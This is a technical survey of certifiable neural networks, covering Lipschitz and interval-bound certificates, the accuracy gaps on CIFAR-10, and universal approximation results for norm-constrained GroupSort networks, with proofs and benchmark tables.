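# Expressive power of certifiable neural networks: universal approximation theorems and their limits

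## What a certificate is, and three reasons a certified network may be less accurate

Certifiable neural networks are classifiers built or trained so that a short computation can prove that small changes to an input will not change the prediction. They are less accurate than ordinary networks, often by a wide margin. To find out whether this is unavoidable, researchers study which functions a network can represent when it must also be easy to certify, and how large it has to be. The main results are universal approximation theorems, which show that a class of networks contains a close match for every function of a given kind, and impossibility results, which show what no network in the class can do.

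An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture as its input $x$, computes a score $F_i(x)$ for each class $i$, and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, often too small to see, computed to change the prediction. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks as a security exercise, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers. Szegedy's group also offered a first explanation, which was that each successive layer of a network can amplify a disturbance. The bounds they computed on the total amplification were very large.

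### Robust networks and certifiable networks

A network is robust at radius $r$ at an input if it makes the same prediction for every input within distance $r$ of that input. A certificate is a computed proof that the network is robust in this sense. A network can be robust at an input without having a certificate there.

Adversarial training produces robustness without certificates. Engineers attack the network while it trains and have it learn from the attacked images. This makes the network harder to fool, but a failed attack doesn't prove that another would fail, and researchers have broken many such defences with stronger attacks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network this way on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allowed an attacker to change every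 pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The network still classified 41.99% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. But a state-of-the-art verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, proved none of the first ten images robust. Ten is a small sample, but if most of the images that survived AutoAttack were robust, a proof should exist for about four of the ten.

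Brau and colleagues give the linear classifier as an example of the opposite case. The distance from an input to its decision boundary has a closed formula, so every prediction comes with a certificate for almost no extra computation. If the boundary is right next to the data, the certificates are correct, but the distances they certify are tiny.

A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable. A network that mistakes a cat for a dog can have a valid certificate for that wrong prediction. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a fixed radius. At any one radius, certified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, which in turn is at most the accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy can be far below accuracy under attack. The predictions of one CIFAR-10 network, for example, are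 mostly much more stable than its certificates can show. *LiST* (2026) reports that this network keeps 32.76% accuracy under attack at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, but has a certified accuracy of only 0.77% at the smaller radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

### The Lipschitz certificate

That network's certificates depend on one number, the Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, with both changes measured in the same $\ell_p$ norm. For $p=2$ the norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and for $p=\infty$ it is the largest change in any single coordinate.

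Let $y$ be the class with the highest score at $x$, and add a perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $r$. Call the resulting change in the scores $u = F(x+\delta) - F(x)$. By the definition of $L$, $\|u\|_p \le Lr$. The lead of class $y$ over some rival $j$ changes by $u_y - u_j$, which is the inner product of $u$ with a vector that has $1$ in position $y$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Hölder's inequality bounds an inner product by the $\ell_p$ norm of one vector times the $\ell_q$ norm of the other, where $\frac1p+\frac1q=1$. The $\ell_q$ norm of the vector with the two entries is $2^{1/q}$. So the lead shrinks by at most $2^{1/q}Lr$, and class $y$ keeps winning as long as $r$ stays below

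$$C(x) = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{L\,2^{1/q}}.$$

The numerator is the margin, the difference between the two top scores. The factor is $\sqrt2$ for Euclidean perturbations ($q=2$) and 2 for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations ($q=1$). If a network has $L=1$ and its top scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the margin is 0.4 and the certificate covers a Euclidean radius of about 0.28. With $L=128$, the constant of the network in *LiST*, the same margin would cover about 0.002. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a variant that bounds the slope $L_j$ of each lead $F_y-F_j$ directly, so the prediction is robust at radius $r$ if every lead exceeds $L_j r$.

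A large margin does not guarantee robustness on its own. Brau and colleagues illustrate this by plotting the margins of two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. A ResNet-56, an ordinary deep image classifier, has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases distances, and has a certified radius of about 0.24. By the certificate formula, its margin must be about 0.34. This is one thirtieth of the ResNet's margin, yet the certified radius is more than three times the distance at which the ResNet fails. The formula also implies that the ResNet's Lipschitz constant $L$ must be at least about 100, since no valid certificate can extend past the decision boundary. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not increase either network's certified radius, because the margin and $L$ would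 both grow tenfold.

The Lipschitz constant $L$ is hard to determine. Lipschitz constants multiply when functions compose, so the product of the layers' constants is always a valid upper bound, but it can be very loose. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 100, and a certificate based on it is a hundred times too small. The usual remedy is to constrain every layer from the start. In a norm-constrained network, each weight matrix has operator norm at most 1, meaning that it lengthens no vector. If the activations are also 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole network. Computing the certificate then takes one evaluation of the network, but training can search only among networks that obey the constraint.

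### Interval bounds

A Lipschitz constant covers all inputs at once. Interval bound propagation (IBP) works on one region at a time and leaves the weights free. It starts from a box, an interval for each pixel value, and passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, list the rules:

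$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d], \qquad -[a,b]=[-b,-a],$$
$$\lambda[a,b]=[\lambda a,\lambda b]\ \text{ for } \lambda\ge 0, \qquad R([a,b])=[R(a),R(b)].$$

Here $R(t)=\max(t,0)$ is the ReLU, the most common activation function. These rules suffice for any ReLU network, since multiplying by a negative weight is a negation followed by a scaling. If the lower bound on the right class's score exceeds the upper bounds on all the other scores, the prediction is robust on the whole box. A box with sides of length $2r$ centered on an image is the set of images within $\ell_\infty$ distance $r$ of it, so interval results are stated in that norm.

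The function $f(x)=x-x$ shows the weakness. It is always 0, but over the interval $[0,1]$ the rules give $[0,1]+[-1,0]=[-1,1]$. Each rule is exact for two quantities that vary independently, but the method does not track that both terms came from the same $x$. In a real network, thousands of neurons depend on the same pixels, and the error grows with depth.

A verifier is sound if every prediction it certifies really is robust. It is complete if it also produces a counterexample whenever a prediction is not robust. A convex relaxation is a convex set that contains all the values a network can take on an input region, and a sound verifier can bound the network's output by bounding that set. Interval bounds are the coarsest common kind of relaxation. A tighter kind uses a triangle to enclose the graph of a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative, which keeps some of the link between the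 neuron's input and its output. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is sound but incomplete. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the known methods take exponential time in the worst case, so the practical interest is in networks for which a fast, incomplete method is good enough.

### What classical universal approximation leaves out

Cybenko (1989) and Hornik et al. (1989) proved early versions of the universal approximation theorem. According to the version used here, for every continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region and every tolerance $\delta>0$, there is a neural network $n$ with $|f(x)-n(x)|\le\delta$ for every $x$ in the region. A robust and accurate classifier is presumably close to some continuous function, so a network can approximate it, but the theorem does not guarantee that the network can be certified.

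The classical theorem controls only a network's values, but certificates that take little compute, such as those from interval analysis, also depend on how the function is written as a network. Baader and colleagues give two ReLU networks that compute the same function exactly. On the box $[0,1]$, interval analysis returns the true range $[0,1]$ for one of them and $[0,\frac32]$ for the other. The same happens with $R(1-R(x))$ and $1-R(x)+R(x-1)$, which can be checked by hand. Both equal 1 up to $x=0$, fall in a straight line to 0 at $x=1$ and stay there. On the box $[0,2]$, interval analysis gives the exact range $[0,1]$ for the first and $[-1,2]$ for the second.

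Lipschitz certificates have a similar problem. A ReLU network that zigzags within a small $\delta$ of a constant function approximates it well in the classical sense, but its slope, and therefore $L$, can be arbitrarily large. Constraining $L$ afterwards may not solve this, because the theorem does not guarantee that any of the good approximations satisfies the constraint.

Baader and colleagues note that the classical theorem would be enough with a complete verifier, because such a verifier's result depends only on the function and not on how the network computes it. Certificates that take little compute need separate theorems, and researchers have proved several. Two of these show that norm-constrained networks with the sorting activation GroupSort can approximate every Lipschitz function, and that interval-certifiable ReLU networks can approximate every continuous function.

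### The size of the accuracy gap

Baader and colleagues asked whether certified training could ever succeed or whether there was a fundamental limit, because certified networks performed poorly in practice. When they wrote, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 without randomised methods was 32.04%, from an interval-trained network with a clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) of 49.49%. Ordinary networks had passed 95% clean accuracy.

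Seven years later, interval-trained networks have barely improved at this radius. Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, reaches 35.84%. The best recent result for the Lipschitz family is in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), whose 1-Lipschitz network has a certified accuracy of 73.2% on the same images, but at a Euclidean radius of 36/255.

| Network | Norm and radius | Clean | Certified | Reported by |
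|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval-trained, earlier record | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 49.49% | 32.04% | Baader and colleagues |
| AD-CERT, interval-trained | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| SortNet, 1-Lipschitz | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |
| LipNeXt, 256M parameters | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| LipNeXt, 512M parameters, extra generated images | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |

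The gap between 73.2% and 35.84% does not show that Lipschitz networks are better, because the two radii allow very different perturbations. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 can shift all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, giving it a Euclidean length of up to about 1.74, twelve times 36/255. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), the 1-Lipschitz BRONet has a certified accuracy of 70.6% at the Euclidean radius but an accuracy of only 21.0% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 8/255. SortNet is the fairer comparison, since its figure uses the same norm and radius as the interval results. It leads them, though it certifies only about two images in five. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" in that setting.

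The small gain on the interval side is probably smaller than it looks. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, well-tuned plain interval training reaches 35.28%, and newer methods add only about half a point. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, also find only marginal progress at larger radii since interval training began. They point out that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test set. When the three tuned on held-out training images instead, the results were worse in every case. Progress is larger at the smaller radius of 2/255, where AD-CERT certifies 65.08%, against 55.99% for plain interval training.

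Little of the remaining loss comes from weak certificates; most comes from the network itself being less accurate. The AD-CERT network has 36.69% accuracy under attack at radius 8/255, less than one point above its certified accuracy, and its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The adversarially trained network that served as its teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under attack. Training for certifiability therefore lowered clean accuracy by almost twenty points and accuracy under attack by about five.

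### Approximation, optimisation and estimation error

Learning theory splits such a shortfall into three parts. Let $A^*$ be the best robust accuracy that any function could reach at the chosen radius. Let $A_{\mathcal F}$ be the best certified accuracy of any network in the class $\mathcal F$ that the engineer is willing to use, $A_n$ the certified accuracy of the network in that class that best fits the $n$ training examples, and $\hat A$ that of the network which training actually delivers. Then

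$$A^*-\hat A \;=\; \underbrace{(A^*-A_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{approximation}} \;+\; \underbrace{(A_{\mathcal F}-A_n)}_{\text{estimation}} \;+\; \underbrace{(A_n-\hat A)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Approximation error means that no network in the class $\mathcal F$ is good enough. Universal approximation theorems address this error, but they let the network grow without limit, while in practice $\mathcal F$ contains networks of some fixed size. A family of networks can have the universal approximation property and still have a large approximation error at every size that is practical to train.

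Optimisation error occurs when the class contains a good network but training does not find it. Baader and colleagues conclude from their theorem that if an accurate network exists that a complete verifier could certify, then an equally accurate interval-certifiable network exists too. A failure to find it therefore means that the network was too small or "the optimizer was unsuccessful". Kaulen and colleagues' results hint that training does matter. By re-tuning CROWN-IBP, an older relative of interval training, they gained nearly six points of clean accuracy at radius 2/255 over the best published results. More expressive networks are unlikely to explain the gain, since the main experiments use the field's standard architecture, but some of it may come from tuning on the test set.

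Estimation error arises when the training data do not single out the good network. Baader and colleagues start their argument with a good network, so they don't have to account for this error, but it is not small. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks. Hu and colleagues kept their 256-million-parameter network fixed and added images from a generative model, and certified accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.2%. When they enlarged the network further without the extra images, clean accuracy kept improving but certified accuracy fell. They attribute this pattern to overfitting on a small dataset. A shortage of expressive power would not produce it, since the larger network can represent more.

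## Approximating Lipschitz functions with GroupSort networks

A Lipschitz network can have a large approximation error either because no function with a small Lipschitz constant separates the classes, or because one does but norm-constrained networks cannot represent it. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, showed that the first reason does not apply to any finite set of examples. If examples of different classes always lie more than $c$ apart, we can place a cone of height $1$ on every example of one class and a cone of height $-1$ on every example of the other, each falling to zero at distance $c/2$. Cones of opposite sign never overlap, and the resulting function has Lipschitz constant $2/c$ and classifies every example correctly under any perturbation shorter than $c/2$.

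In CIFAR-10, 95% of the images lie at least 0.392 from the nearest image of another class in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. On those images the cone function would be robust at radius 0.196 (about 50/255), which is about six times the radius at which SortNet certifies two in five test images. Huster and colleagues add that the function would probably generalise poorly to new images, since it only memorises the old ones. Its existence still leaves open whether a network can represent functions like it and have a tight certificate.

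In *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019) call a class of networks a universal Lipschitz approximator if, for every 1-Lipschitz function $f$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, it contains a 1-Lipschitz network $g$ that stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$. The classical theorem does not require $g$ to be 1-Lipschitz. It is enough to consider the constant 1, because an $M$-Lipschitz function is $M$ times a 1-Lipschitz one, and a network can multiply its output by $M$.

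### Why classical constructions fail

The classical proofs put no limit on the weights, and the networks they construct typically have large Lipschitz constants, as Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, point out. The trouble already starts with the absolute value. A ReLU network with two hidden neurons computes it exactly:

$$|x| = R(x)+R(-x).$$

The function is 1-Lipschitz, but the certificate uses the product of the layers' norms. In the $\ell_\infty$ setting, the operator norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The hidden layer has weights $1$ and $-1$ in separate rows, so its norm is 1. The output layer has the single row $(1,1)$, so its norm is 2. The product bound is therefore 2, twice the true constant. The norm constraint forces the output weights to shrink to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the network then computes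 $|x|/2$.

No other weights do better with one hidden layer. Such a network has the form $\sum_i c_i R(a_i x+b_i)+d$. As $x$ increases, each neuron switches on or off once, which changes the network's slope by $c_i|a_i|$, so the total change is at most $\sum_i |c_i||a_i|$. Under the $\infty$-norm constraint, every $|a_i|$ is at most 1 and the $|c_i|$ sum to at most 1, so this sum is at most 1. Under the 2-norm constraint, Cauchy–Schwarz gives the same limit. The slope of $|x|$ changes by 2, from $-1$ to $1$, so one hidden layer can represent at most half of $|x|$ under either constraint.

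Huster and colleagues proved that extra layers don't help for the $\infty$-norm. Their proof uses a function's intrinsic variability, which is the total variation of its slope along a line plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends. A straight line of slope 1 has variability $0+1+1=2$, and $|x|$ has $2+1+1=4$. A weighted sum of functions has at most the correspondingly weighted sum of their variabilities, and applying a ReLU never increases variability. A network whose layer norms multiply to $k$ therefore has variability at most $2k$, whatever its depth, so representing $|x|$ requires $k\ge2$. A "W" with slopes of $\pm1$ has variability 8 and requires $k\ge4$, which makes its certificates four times too small. Each further turn adds 1 to the required $k$.

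The same bound rules out close approximations. If a network stays within $\varepsilon$ of $|x|$ on $[-1,1]$, its slope must be at most $-(1-2\varepsilon)$ at some point and at least $1-2\varepsilon$ at another point further right. Its variability is then at least $4(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $k=1$ this cannot exceed 2, so $\varepsilon\ge\frac14$. The one-layer network $|x|/2+\frac14$ attains this error, so adding layers cannot reduce it.

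Huster and colleagues saw signs of the same limit in training. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and penalised the product of the layers' norms. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified region at first, but then only reduced accuracy. Certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, and adding capacity did not noticeably improve them. They concluded that the networks were underfitting and that certified training needed more expressive models. Hu and colleagues found the opposite eight years later, when their much larger networks overfitted CIFAR-10.

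The argument does not carry over to the 2-norm, so Euclidean certificates needed a separate result. Huster and colleagues try to extend the argument by stating that a matrix's 2-norm never exceeds its $\infty$-norm, but the column $(1,1)$ has a 2-norm of $\sqrt2$ and an $\infty$-norm of 1.

### Gradient norm preservation

Anil and colleagues supplied one by looking at the gradient. Backpropagation computes the gradient of a network's output by multiplying the layers' Jacobians (their matrices of partial derivatives), starting from the output. In a norm-constrained network, no layer can increase the gradient's norm. A layer preserves the norm if it doesn't decrease it either.

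The first theorem in "Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation" covers networks whose weight matrices have 2-norm at most 1 and whose activations are 1-Lipschitz, non-decreasing and applied to each neuron separately. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all qualify. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere (that is, except on a set of zero volume), the network computes a linear function.

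The proof works backwards from the output. For a network with $L$ layers and a single output, the gradient is

$$\nabla f = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1}\cdots D_1 W_1,$$

where the diagonal matrix $D_l$ contains the slopes of the activations in layer $l$, each between 0 and 1. No factor can lengthen the gradient, so if its final length is 1, no factor shortened it. The last matrix $W_L$ is a single row $w$, and multiplying it by $D_{L-1}$ must leave its length unchanged:

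$$\|w\|_2^2-\|wD_{L-1}\|_2^2=\sum_i (1-d_i^2)\,w_i^2=0.$$

No term of this sum is negative, so every term is zero. Each neuron therefore either has slope $d_i=1$ or doesn't affect the output. The activations that affect the output only pass their inputs on, so the last two layers merge into one linear layer. By repeating the argument, we can merge the whole network into a single linear function.

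ReLU has slope 1 where a neuron is active and 0 elsewhere, so it preserves the gradient norm only where the neuron is active. If a neuron is active on every input, its ReLU adds no nonlinearity.

The theorem holds only if the activations never decrease. The activation $|t|$ has slope $-1$ or $1$, so it also preserves the length of the gradient. Anil and colleagues show that under the 2-norm constraint, it is exactly as expressive as the sorting activation they recommend.

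Unit gradients matter for certification because the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. Brau and colleagues consider a two-class network whose single score $F$ is zero on the boundary. If $F$ is 1-Lipschitz, then $|F(x)|$ is at most the distance from $x$ to the boundary, so it serves as a certificate. The best possible certificate is the distance itself. A ReLU network under the 2-norm constraint can therefore have perfect certificates everywhere only if its decision boundary is flat.

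The theorem rules out a gradient of exactly 1, but deep networks can still come close. A ReLU can switch off a neuron that carries only a small part of the gradient. If this turns the gradient by an angle $\alpha$, the gradient's length is multiplied by $\cos\alpha$, a loss of about $\alpha^2/2$. The absolute value needs a total turn of $\pi$, which a network can spread over $n$ layers of two neurons each. The resulting function has slope $1$ on the right and $-\cos^n(\pi/n)$ on the left, which is about $-0.61$ for ten layers and $-0.95$ for a hundred. Under the 2-norm constraint, ReLU networks can therefore approximate $|x|$ arbitrarily well, but the depth required is excessive for a function with one kink.

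Anil and colleagues also checked whether the conflict appears on a real task. They trained ReLU and sorting networks on MNIST, with weights constrained to make each network 10-Lipschitz, and measured how much each amplified small changes to the training images. The largest amplification was close to 8 in the ReLU network, while the sorting network came much nearer to the permitted 10. Without the constraint, almost no ReLU neurons were active on more than 40% of the images, but under the tightest constraint about a tenth were active on all of them and so contributed nothing nonlinear. Anil and colleagues caution that it is unclear how this affects what the network can represent.

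### The GroupSort activation

GroupSort divides the values in a layer into groups of a fixed size and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, and with a single group FullSort. Take the values $(3,1,2,5)$ in groups of two, sorted upwards. The first pair changes places, the second pair is already in order, and the result is $(1,3,2,5)$. For all nearby inputs the same values change places, so around this point GroupSort is a linear map with the Jacobian

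$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in every row and column. The same holds at every input where no two values in a group tie. A permutation only reorders the entries of a vector, so it leaves every $\ell_p$ norm unchanged. GroupSort is therefore 1-Lipschitz in every such norm and never shortens a gradient. It is still nonlinear because different inputs call for different permutations. The proof above does not apply to it because each output depends on a group of neurons rather than one.

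MaxMin solves the absolute value problem with one hidden layer. The hidden layer computes $(x,-x)$, MaxMin sorts this into $(|x|,-|x|)$, and the output weights $(1,0)$ select $|x|$. Every row has an absolute sum of 1, as the $\infty$-norm constraint requires. Under the 2-norm constraint, the column $(1,-1)$ has norm $\sqrt2$, so it must be divided by $\sqrt2$. The sorted values are then $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$, and the output weights $(1/\sqrt2,\,-1/\sqrt2)$ combine them into $|x|$. This works only because both sorted values are multiples of $|x|$.

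MaxMin networks can represent every function that ReLU networks can, because MaxMin turns the pair $(x,0)$ into $R(x)$ and $-R(-x)$. With unlimited depth, the group size doesn't affect which functions a network can represent either. FullSort can reproduce MaxMin if the biases first separate the pairs' values enough that sorting never mixes them. Conversely, many MaxMin layers with permutation matrices between them can reproduce FullSort by bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbours. None of these steps violates the norm constraint.

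### A lemma about maxima and minima

Anil and colleagues adapt the Stone–Weierstrass theorem to prove that GroupSort networks can approximate every Lipschitz function. The original theorem is used to show that a family of functions can approximate all continuous functions. They call a set of functions a lattice if it contains the pointwise maximum $\max(f,g)$ and minimum $\min(f,g)$ of any two functions $f$ and $g$ in the set.

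Let $X$ be a compact metric space with distance $d$ and at least two points. Every closed and bounded subset of $\mathbb R^n$ is compact. Let $\mathcal L$ be a lattice of 1-Lipschitz functions on $X$ that separates points, meaning that for any two different points $x,y$ and any two numbers $a,b$ with $|a-b|\le d(x,y)$, some $f$ in $\mathcal L$ has $f(x)=a$ and $f(y)=b$. By the restricted Stone–Weierstrass lemma, $\mathcal L$ then contains functions arbitrarily close to every 1-Lipschitz function on $X$.

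The restriction is that $|a-b|\le d(x,y)$. A 1-Lipschitz function's values at two points cannot differ by more than the distance between them, so the lemma requires only pairs of values that such a function can take.

To prove it, choose a 1-Lipschitz target $g$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, and fix a point $x$. For every other point $y$, the values $g(x)$ and $g(y)$ differ by at most $d(x,y)$, so $\mathcal L$ contains a function $f_y$ that agrees with $g$ at both points. Elsewhere $f_y$ may be far too high. But by continuity it stays below $g+\varepsilon$ on some open set $V_y$ around $y$, which also contains $x$. The sets $V_y$ cover $X$, and by compactness finitely many of them, $V_{y_1},\dots,V_{y_n}$, are enough. Now take

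$$F_x=\min(f_{y_1},\dots,f_{y_n}).$$

At any point of $X$, at least one of these functions is below $g+\varepsilon$, so their minimum is below $g+\varepsilon$ everywhere. The minimum equals $g$ at $x$ because each of the functions does.

$F_x$ may be far too low in other places, and maxima correct this in the same way. Around $x$ there is an open set $U_x$ on which $F_x$ stays above $g-\varepsilon$. Build such a function for every $x$ in $X$. Finitely many of the sets, $U_{x_1},\dots,U_{x_m}$, cover the space, and

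$$G=\max(F_{x_1},\dots,F_{x_m})$$

is above $g-\varepsilon$ everywhere. It is also below $g+\varepsilon$, since each $F_{x_j}$ is. As $\mathcal L$ is a lattice, it contains $G$, which completes the proof.

Since $f_y$ and $g$ are both 1-Lipschitz, their difference changes by at most twice the distance moved, so $V_y$ contains the ball of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around $y$. The lemma therefore needs about as many functions as the number of such balls required to cover $X$, which grows exponentially with the dimension.

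### The universal approximation theorem

Anil and colleagues' main theorem applies the lemma to MaxMin networks with a single output. It measures distances between inputs in a chosen $\ell_p$ norm and constrains the first weight matrix differently from the others:

$$\|W_1\|_{p,\infty}=\sup_{\|x\|_p=1}\|W_1x\|_\infty\le 1, \qquad \|W_l\|_\infty\le 1 \ \text{ for } l\ge 2.$$

In terms of rows, each row of $W_1$ must have $\ell_q$ norm at most 1, with $\frac1p+\frac1q=1$ as before, and in every later matrix the absolute values in each row must sum to at most 1. For Euclidean inputs, the rows of $W_1$ are vectors of length at most 1. The theorem states that, under these constraints, MaxMin networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded subset of $\mathbb R^n$ as closely as desired. Anil and colleagues state it with norms equal to 1. Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021),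 in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, restate it with norms of at most 1, which makes the proof slightly simpler.

All networks in the class are 1-Lipschitz. The $\ell_\infty$ distance between two outputs of the first layer is at most the $\ell_p$ distance between the corresponding inputs, and neither MaxMin nor any later matrix can increase an $\ell_\infty$ distance.

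The class also separates points. Given $x\ne y$ and $|a-b|\le\|x-y\|_p$, choose a vector $v$ with $\|v\|_q=1$ and $v\cdot(x-y)=\|x-y\|_p$. Such a vector exists because Hölder's inequality can hold with equality. The linear function

$$f(z)=b+\frac{a-b}{\|x-y\|_p}\;v\cdot(z-y)$$

equals $b$ at $y$ and $a$ at $x$. Its weight vector has $\ell_q$ norm $|a-b|/\|x-y\|_p\le1$, so it is a valid network with one layer.

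It remains to show that the class is a lattice. Take two networks $f$ and $g$ from the class, of the same depth for now, and run them side by side as one network. Its first weight matrix is that of $f$ stacked on top of that of $g$. The constraint applies to each row separately and stacking changes no row, so the stacked matrix satisfies it. Each later matrix has the two original matrices as blocks on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

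$$W_l=\begin{pmatrix}W_l^f&0\\0&W_l^g\end{pmatrix}.$$

The added zeros don't change the absolute row sums. The final layer of the combined network computes the pair $(f(x),g(x))$. Another MaxMin sorts this pair into $(\max(f,g)(x),\,\min(f,g)(x))$, and the output weights $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ select the maximum or the minimum, respectively.

If one network is shallower, we can match its depth to the other's by inserting layers with the identity matrix after one of its MaxMin layers. The pairs are already in order, so sorting them again changes nothing. The class is therefore a lattice that separates points, and the theorem follows from the lemma.

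The absolute value network above is the smallest instance of this construction, with $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=-x$. Computing $|x|-1$ and $1-|x|$ in parallel and taking their maximum gives the "W" with two hidden layers of four neurons and a product bound of 1, whereas ReLU networks need a bound of at least 4. The ReLU bound exceeds 1 at the sorting step. ReLU networks can compute a maximum as $\max(f,g)=f+R(g-f)$, but even with the best scaling of the weights this formula has a product bound of 3, and each further maximum multiplies the excess.

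The stacking step fails for the 2-norm. Stacking two matrices that each have a largest singular value of 1 can produce a matrix whose largest singular value is $\sqrt2$, as the column $(1,1)$ shows. Dividing by $\sqrt2$ restores the constraint, but the sorted pair is then $\max(f,g)/\sqrt2$ and $\min(f,g)/\sqrt2$. The first entry is too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and in general the second cannot be used to restore it. Most networks trained for Euclidean certificates use the 2-norm in every layer, so this theorem does not cover them. In experiments, Anil and colleagues found no Lipschitz function that such GroupSort networks failed to approximate, but they left open whether these networks are universal. The ReLU's limits can also be avoided without sorting. Brau and colleagues report that *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves universality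 for residual ReLU networks, which add a layer's input to its output.

The theorem covers only functions with a single output, but a classifier with ten classes needs ten. Anil and colleagues extend it to any number of outputs when both inputs and outputs use the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A vector-valued function is 1-Lipschitz in that norm exactly when each of its components is, so one can approximate the components separately and run the networks in parallel. Brau and colleagues describe the general vector-valued case as unknown, but they must be referring to other norms.

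Later work sharpened the theorem in two ways. Tanielian and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks under the same constraints represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function exactly, and they also bounded the size required. Cohen and colleagues limited the depth. They proved that three-layer FullSort networks, which sort only twice, are already universal in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Their proof starts from the fact that every continuous piecewise linear function is a minimum of maxima of linear functions,

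$$f=\min_i\;\max_{j\in s_i} f_j .$$

FullSort can find the largest of any number of values in one layer, so two sorts suffice for this formula. MaxMin compares values in pairs, so it needs about $\log_2 m$ layers to find the largest of $m$ values. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, two-layer FullSort networks, which sort only once, failed to fit a surface made of three planes that three-layer networks fit exactly. Cohen and colleagues had no proof that two layers can never be enough.

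### What trained networks reach

To measure how much of this expressive power remains after training, Anil and colleagues needed a task whose best 1-Lipschitz solution is known, so they chose one based on the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. By a duality theorem, it also equals the largest possible difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's average values on the two distributions. A 1-Lipschitz network trained to maximise this difference therefore can't score above the true distance, apart from sampling error.

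Anil and colleagues used two distributions, one with all its mass at the origin and the other spread evenly over the sphere of radius 1. All the mass has to move a distance of 1, so the optimum is 1. The cone $f(x)=\|x\|_2$ attains it, while a linear function gives 0. They trained 2-norm-constrained networks with four activations, including Maxout, which keeps only the largest value in each group.

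| Input dimension | Depth | ReLU | Maxout | MaxMin | FullSort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 7 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

With 512 input dimensions and seven layers, ReLU networks reach less than half of the optimum, and four extra layers improved their result by only 0.03. Maxout networks do little better. Anil and colleagues note that their universality proof also works with Maxout under an $\infty$-norm constraint, but under the 2-norm constraint, discarding the smaller values reduces the gradient's norm.

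MaxMin and FullSort networks can represent the same functions when depth is unlimited, yet MaxMin reaches only 0.88 while FullSort reaches 1.00. Seven layers are far too few for a MaxMin network to bubble-sort 512 values, so some of the shortfall may be approximation error at this depth. The rise from 0.72 to 0.88 between three and seven layers fits that explanation. The rest may be optimisation error, but the scores alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

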